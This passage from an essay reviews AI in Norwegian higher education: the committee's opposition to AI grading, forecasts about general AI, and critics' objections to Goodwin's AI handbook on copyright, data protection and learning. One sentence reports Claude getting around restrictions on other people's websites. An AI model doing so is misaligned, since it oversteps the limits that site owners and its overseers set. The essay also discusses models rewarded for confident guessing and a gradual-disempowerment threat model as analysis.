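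The committee also opposes AI grading, even as support for a human examiner. It writes that developers could already build systems that in many cases grade as well as experts, according to Forskerforum's *Vil forby KI-sensur*. Still, the committee objects that outsiders can't easily check how a system reached a grade, that the law forbids AI grading and that the systems have known weaknesses. In two trials the AI avoided both the top and the bottom grades, and it can undervalue unusual but good answers.

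Stefan Schauber, who researches assessment at the University of Oslo, thinks the ban comes five years too late because many teachers already check answers with AI. His colleague Gunnar Rye Bergersen wonders how anyone would enforce it. Schauber finds that AI grades answers of up to 500 words quite well when it has good marking guidelines. If he is right, AI will change exams a lot, but cheaper and more consistent grading would also make it easier to keep using them.

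The answer to Goodwin's question is that an exam is supposed to show what the student can do, and a person who can't do the work unaided will struggle to notice when AI gets it wrong. He is more convincing when he says that education has to change. The rector of the University of Stavanger wants universities to rethink teaching, exams and grading, according to *Rektor* (Amundsen, 2026). The government has not yet decided on the committee's advice, but abolition by 2029 looks very unlikely. School exams also continue on a large scale. Pupils took 174,900 centrally set exams in upper secondary schools in spring 2025, and all such written exams are to use a secure browser from spring 2027, according to a document from Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament.

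### Politicians, robots and space

Goodwin suggested that AI could replace committees and quarrelling experts in helping politicians decide on anything from bike paths to hospitals. Some politicians already consult AI, including Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT for a second opinion. But the results can be poor. In spring 2025, the newspaper iTromsø revealed that the municipality of Tromsø had used AI for a report on school closures that cited nonexistent research. The Norwegian government also still uses committees, and had one study AI's effects on universities for twenty months.

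The military forecast was safe, since Andersen said the arms race was already under way. Both researchers expected China to lead it, which is hard to judge from public information. The forecast about the body is much further from coming true. Researchers have used magnets to steer tiny drug carriers through animals' blood vessels, but robots that repair muscles on their own are not a routine treatment anywhere.

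Goodwin also expected AI to be exploring space by 2029, "with Elon Musk at the forefront". The reason given in the article is that interplanetary travel takes thousands of years, which is true of journeys to other stars, but a probe reaches Mars in about seven months. On a generous reading, the forecast had already come true when he made it, because NASA's Perseverance rover has been choosing parts of its own route on Mars since 2021.

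The assistants Andersen described have partly arrived. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT feature that researches topics overnight and presents its findings in the morning without a new request. His other example, a household robot that has a meal ready the moment its owner feels hungry, is still a long way off.

### Has general AI arrived?

Neither researcher expected true general AI by 2029. Andersen thought there might be "some kind of Frankenstein AI" that combines several kinds of system. Goodwin expected a surprise breakthrough to bring general AI closer. He didn't say what would count as one, but a good candidate came within the year, when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. This language model was trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming.

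Whether the main forecast still holds depends on how general AI is defined. The article describes it as a technology that can master multiple tasks as well as humans do, and contrasts it with ChatGPT, which was good at text, and Midjourney, which was good at images. By that standard, general AI is already here, since a single model now handles text and images, writes software and does advanced mathematics. AI systems also took the top two places in a forecasting contest open to people, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

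A stricter definition would require a system to do most intellectual work about as reliably as a competent employee, including noticing its own mistakes. The FrontierCode result is evidence that the models don't yet meet this definition, since software is one of the things they do best. Goodwin and Andersen are still right by this definition, but two years remain, and their forecast looks less likely to hold than it did in 2024.

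Goodwin again objected to an inflated label when Donald Trump ordered the US government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". He said that calling AI super doesn't make it more intelligent, and that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, according to *Ut mot Trumps KI-omdøping* (Rognsvåg, 2026). Superintelligence usually means a system far better than people at nearly everything, so he could deny that it exists and still accept that general AI has arrived.

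## The two books of 2026 and the dispute over the handbook

Goodwin based the Handbook of Artificial Intelligence, his guide for higher education, on "KI-skole" ("AI school"), his series of 11 articles in Khrono. Holme and Espeland note that much of the book is therefore free to read in principle. A course page at UiA, the University of Agder, lists the first six instalments. The series began on 12 January 2025 with everyday uses of AI, then covered ways of "talking" to a model, useful tools, and help with language and presentations. The fifth instalment was about how AI can fool people, and the sixth, on 10 March, was about AI as a researcher's personal assistant.

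The book has 320 pages and teaches largely through tasks. Holme and Espeland give page numbers for several of them:

| Page | Task or advice |
|---|---|
| 50 | Have ChatGPT write a reflection text |
| 70 | Analyse datasets with AI |
| 78–79 | Upload a research article for a summary, or draft reports, surveys, spreadsheets and whole books |
| 116–117 | Find relevant articles, upload them to ChatGPT and have it suggest hypotheses |
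| 130 | Upload a textbook some weeks before an exam |
| 190 | Upload 5–10 articles to NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning documents |

The closing chapter is called "Ethics and pitfalls". Its section on "distance from learning" starts on page 317.

### The exchange in Forskerforum

Forskerforum, the magazine of a Norwegian researchers' union, reviewed the book under the headline "Goodwin viser hvordan språkmodeller kan avlaste travle studenter, undervisere og forskere" (Goodwin shows how language models can relieve busy students, teachers and researchers).

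Two employees of Kristiania, a private university college in Oslo, criticised the handbook on 4 November 2026. Geir Holme is a specialist librarian there, and Ellen Sofia Nilsson Espeland lectures and runs a programme in HR and technology. They welcome the idea of such a handbook and praise Goodwin's creative ideas and solid list of tools. But they think he explains at length how to use AI and says little about whether people should. They accuse him of inviting readers to break copyright law, leaving data protection out of his advice on datasets, exposing students to charges of plagiarism and treating ethics almost as an afterthought.

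Goodwin replied with "Å vise hva KI kan, er ikke å oppfordre til juks" (Showing what AI can do is not encouraging cheating). That distinction is sound for some of the tasks. A student who has ChatGPT write a reflection text just to see how good it is hasn't deceived anyone, and teachers need to know how good such texts are before they set an assignment. The distinction is less useful for the uploads, because doing the exercise may itself break a rule, whatever the student does afterwards.

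### Is it illegal to upload an article?

Holme and Espeland write that Goodwin calls copyright a "legal challenge" on page 130, and they answer that his examples are simply breaches of Norwegian law. Before that page, he tells readers several times to upload articles. He also mentions that he uploaded the handbook to ChatGPT and that a student could do the same with any published textbook.

Norway's Copyright Act gives authors control over copying, including temporary digital copies. Uploading a PDF makes a copy on a company's server, so the reader needs permission or an exception in the law. Whether there is one depends on the text:

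- Goodwin wrote the handbook, so he can upload it unless his contract with the publisher prevents him.
- Many research articles carry an open licence. The most common one lets anybody copy the article for any purpose, provided they credit the authors.
- For other published works, the law allows single copies for private use. A student's own reading probably qualifies, but it is unclear whether the exception still applies when the copy goes to a company that may keep it or train a model on it. The library's contract with a journal may also forbid the upload.

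Universities have a separate agreement with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of authors and publishers. Kopinor's *Mønsteravtale universiteter og høgskoler 2025–2029* (2026) covers copying that the institution initiates, including set texts for its students. The limit is 15 percent of a book, according to *Ny mønsteravtale med Kopinor* from UHR, the council that negotiated for the universities. That is 48 pages of a book as long as Goodwin's, so the agreement would not allow uploading a whole textbook even if it covers AI services.

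The advice to students is stricter than this reading of the law. Søk & Skriv's *Kunstig intelligens i utdanning*, part of a Norwegian guide to academic writing, tells them never to share copyrighted material with open tools such as ChatGPT, because the text may become part of the tool and reach other users, which it treats as a breach of copyright. The guide does allow students to ask a "safe" AI tool to summarise a source's argument, provided they check the summary, and it mentions chat services that universities provide. Goodwin could therefore have kept many of his tasks by adding a note about licences and sending readers to a different tool.

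The law was also under revision. GramArt (2026), an organisation for recording artists, commented in June on a bill to bring two EU copyright directives into Norwegian law. Fotografforbundet's *Høringsinnspill Prop. 41 LS* asked parliament to hold back the bill's rules on text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts or data. The EU rules let research organisations copy works for this purpose if they already have lawful access. Others may also do so unless the rights holder has opted out. Such rules would give a researcher who analyses a hundred articles a firmer legal basis, though it is debatable whether asking a chatbot for one summary counts as mining.

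The government's committee on AI in higher education discussed copyright "as a challenge" in its chapter on learning, according to Regjeringen.no's *Referat fra syvende utvalgsmøte* (2026). Holme and Espeland are right that a general invitation to upload any textbook is bad advice. But they go too far in calling all the examples illegal, since an openly licensed article can be uploaded legally.

### Survey answers and other personal data

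The complaint about datasets is stronger. Holme and Espeland write that Goodwin's section on analysing them doesn't mention the Personal Data Act, which makes the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, part of Norwegian law. The act applies to any information about an identifiable person, even without a name. If a small college surveyed its staff, for example, the answers "woman, 61, teaches Greek" might point to only one employee. The act doesn't apply to a table of fish weights or to survey data that are truly anonymous.

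If an outside company processes personal data for a university, the GDPR requires a contract that limits what the company may do with the data. The University of Oslo (UiO) told its staff early on that they could not use ChatGPT for personal data without such a contract. OsloMet, another university in Oslo, has one with Sikt, a state agency that runs an AI chat service for higher education. OsloMet staff may enter internal data there, which the university marks yellow, but nothing more sensitive. The service uses an OpenAI model, so it differs from ChatGPT more in the contract and data handling than in the technology.

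A sentence or two in the section on datasets would have dealt with this. The omission is also surprising from a member of Norway's privacy appeals board.

### Cheating and learning

Kristiania sometimes counts reflection notes toward a grade, so Holme and Espeland warn that a student who hands in a note written by ChatGPT commits plagiarism. But rules differ between courses. OsloMet's *Veiledning for bruk av kunstig intelligens i studentoppgaver* treats AI tools as ordinary study aids that students may use whenever an assignment permits "all aids". Søk & Skriv warns that handing in finished text from a language model can count as cheating and tells students to check the rules for their own course.

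Trattner (2026) proposes a better test than authorship in *«Skrev KI dette?» er feil spørsmål*. He argues that academic honesty should depend on what the text is meant to prove, not on who wrote the sentences. A reflection note is meant to prove that the student has reflected, so an AI-written one fails completely, but a lab report with AI-corrected spelling may still show everything it should.

Goodwin's advice from the summer is closer to his critics' position than their article suggests. Digi.no's *Det er greit å bruke KI, så lenge du er ærlig på det* (2026), written by the University of Agder's communications staff, reports on a podcast in which he and Elisabeth Asser rated uses of AI green, yellow or red. Spell-checking and finding weaknesses in one's own text got green. Summarising an article one ought to have read got yellow, although the handbook offers article summaries as a standard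 use. A first draft of a personal speech got red, and a scientific text a deeper red. They considered an opinion piece the worst case. "If the language model writes it for you, it is no longer your opinion," Goodwin said.

He thinks AI use is acceptable at least as long as people are honest about it, and he considers shame the wrong response. Even so, he has stopped using dashes, which he likes, because they have become a mark of AI text. But in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found in a series of experiments that people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed them. Disclosing the use of a forbidden aid also doesn't make it permitted.

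Plagiarism is the smaller problem for a student who wants to learn. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than students without AI, but did 17 percent worse on a later test taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers improved even more in practice, and the harm to their test results largely disappeared.

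This supports Holme and Espeland's view that the purpose of a task should come before the choice of tool. The relief promised in the headline clearly benefits a researcher who needs an overview by Friday, but a student often learns through the effort. A warning on page 317 will come too late for readers who work through the tasks in order. Goodwin had put one set of warnings fifth of 11 in Khrono, so he didn't have to save them for last.

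### "Just as real" as human intelligence

Holme and Espeland quote page 19, where Goodwin writes that AI is not the opposite of human intelligence and that the intelligence that arises in ChatGPT is "just as real as the intelligence that arises in me and you". They call this so oversimplified that it borders on being wrong. They write that ChatGPT has no inner life, emotions or consciousness, and no established relationship to truth. They fear that the claim will strengthen students' already excessive trust in ChatGPT's answers, especially because Goodwin gives little argument for it.

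*Viktigheten av presisjon i KI-debatten* (2026), a blog post from Nord universitet in northern Norway, makes a similar argument. It describes chatbots as statistical text generators that do not understand as people do, and objects to words such as "thinks" because they make the programs seem human.

Goodwin's claim is easier to defend for anyone who judges intelligence by results, as Tegmark does. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a questioner could tell a machine's written answers from a person's. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence*. Their measure is, in simplified notation,

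intelligence = the sum, over all tasks, of (2^−K × average success at the task)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Nobody can calculate the full sum, but the formula shows why breadth matters. Given ten tasks of equal weight that add up to 1, a chess program that masters one and fails the rest scores 0.1. A system that manages 60 percent on each scores 0.6. Feelings and consciousness don't appear anywhere in the formula.

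In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. It would talk like a person, yet it seems wrong to call it intelligent, so judging intelligence must take into account how a system produces its answers as well as how it performs.

A language model can't work like Block's machine, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^94 sequences of only 20 pieces, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The model has to find patterns that also apply to sentences outside its training data. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for such a pattern in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could then work out where the pieces stood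 from the activity inside the network. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal there. Part of the network worked as a model of the board, which is more than "statistical text generator" usually implies. But this was a toy system, and the result shows nothing about feelings.

Blindsight suggests that people can also process information usefully without experiencing it. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex insist that they can't see an object, but point to it far more accurately than chance would allow. ChatGPT's lack of an inner life is therefore a good objection if Goodwin means that it has a mind like ours, but not if he means that it can solve problems. "Just as real" could mean either, which is too ambiguous for a textbook.

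If the sentence is about ability, it fits The Myth of the Machines, whose publisher wrote that nobody knows how AI could become conscious. But a claim about experience would contradict the earlier description.

Holme and Espeland's point about truth is a better objection, since it concerns performance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues traced part of the problem to grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30 percent sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from saying it doesn't know. If a wrong answer lost one point, the expected score for guessing would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model would do better to admit doubt. Developers who train models to do well on the usual tests thus reward confident guesses. Students have good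 reason to check the answers even if the intelligence behind them is real.

The critics also object to instructions that cast ChatGPT as "the world's best teacher", because Goodwin doesn't explain that the phrase won't make it one. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), by Mingqian Zheng and colleagues, supports this objection. The researchers tested 162 roles on several models and found that assigning a role did not generally improve answers to factual questions. A role may still help with tone or level, and Søk & Skriv itself suggests casting AI as a critic or a fellow student.

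But a language model can be better than its training material, contrary to what the critics claim. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games between weak players, and it came to play better than any of them. The players made different mistakes, so the moves they most often agreed on were better than any one player's choices.

### The carpenter's hammer

In the August article, Goodwin compared AI to a tool, saying that if a carpenter misuses it and the house turns out crooked, "we don't blame the hammer". Asser agreed that the carpenter is responsible, but argued that a hammer doesn't tell the carpenter where the nail should go, whereas a language model carries a view of the world that its user may not notice. Developers train the model on novels, blogs, propaganda and hate speech, and it passes on some of the prejudice in those texts.

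In *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy*, Engen (2026) goes further and argues that AI is not a tool at all, because tools are predictable and do not behave arbitrarily. This definition is too strict, since a weather forecast is a useful tool even though it is often wrong. But unpredictability still matters when assigning blame. A carpenter can see where a hammer will land, whereas Anthropic's staff did not foresee that Claude would get around restrictions on other people's websites. People do blame the manufacturer if the head flies off a hammer in normal use.

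The hammer comparison also fits badly with page 19. If ChatGPT's intelligence is as real as a person's, it resembles a hired assistant more than a hammer, and when an assistant makes a mistake, people also ask who trained and supervised them. Goodwin can reasonably hold students responsible for what they hand in, but the comparison is much less suitable for deciding what AI companies should be held responsible for.

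Goodwin's argument about schools was more practical. The government wants AI out of primary school, but he is sceptical because ordinary products such as Google's search engine and Word now include it. He asked where pupils would learn to use AI if not at school. Asser was more in favour of slowing down, but also wanted critical thinking in the curriculum.

### The Technological Human and the loss of control

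Cappelen Damm Agency classes The Technological Human as narrative non-fiction at an academic level, under both science and social studies. According to the publisher, technology has defined humanity since the first toolmakers and let people conquer nature. Now, with AI and biotechnology, "our control is gradually slipping" as technology becomes part of people's identity and changes how they understand life, health, work and war.

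The long history is plausible. Archaeologists have found stone tools in Kenya that are about 3.3 million years old, roughly half a million years older than the earliest known fossils of the human genus. Humans therefore evolved in surroundings that already included tools.

The phrase about control is harder to interpret. It seems to mean dependence, since the publisher links it to technology becoming woven into people's lives, but it could also mean that machines stop obeying. Artificial fertiliser is an older example of such dependence. By common estimates it helps feed about half the world's population, so humanity can't just stop using it, although nobody decided to become dependent on it.

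AI may create such dependence by weakening skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before they started using AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it. Other changes at the clinics may explain the drop, but it fits Asser's remark that people get worse at what they do less.

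Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues take this argument to its extreme in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies and states have to take some account of people because they depend on people's work, taxes and support. If AI supplies more and more of what they need, that pressure weakens, and people could permanently lose their influence without any machine rebelling. But voters and governments can notice the change and pass laws, if they act while they still have influence. The publisher doesn't say how far Goodwin follows such reasoning. Gradual dependence is at least compatible with *The Myth of the Machines*, whose publisher dismissed a sudden escape by weapons.

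The sentence about control does not predict human extinction, and the September article in Forskning.no doesn't show that Goodwin predicts it either. The article presents the views of five Agder researchers after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. The remark that predictions of extinction have little support in research comes from a picture caption that credits only "one of the experts", so it can't be attributed to Goodwin. His comment on Trump's new name for AI was that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, which doesn't show how dangerous he thinks it would be.
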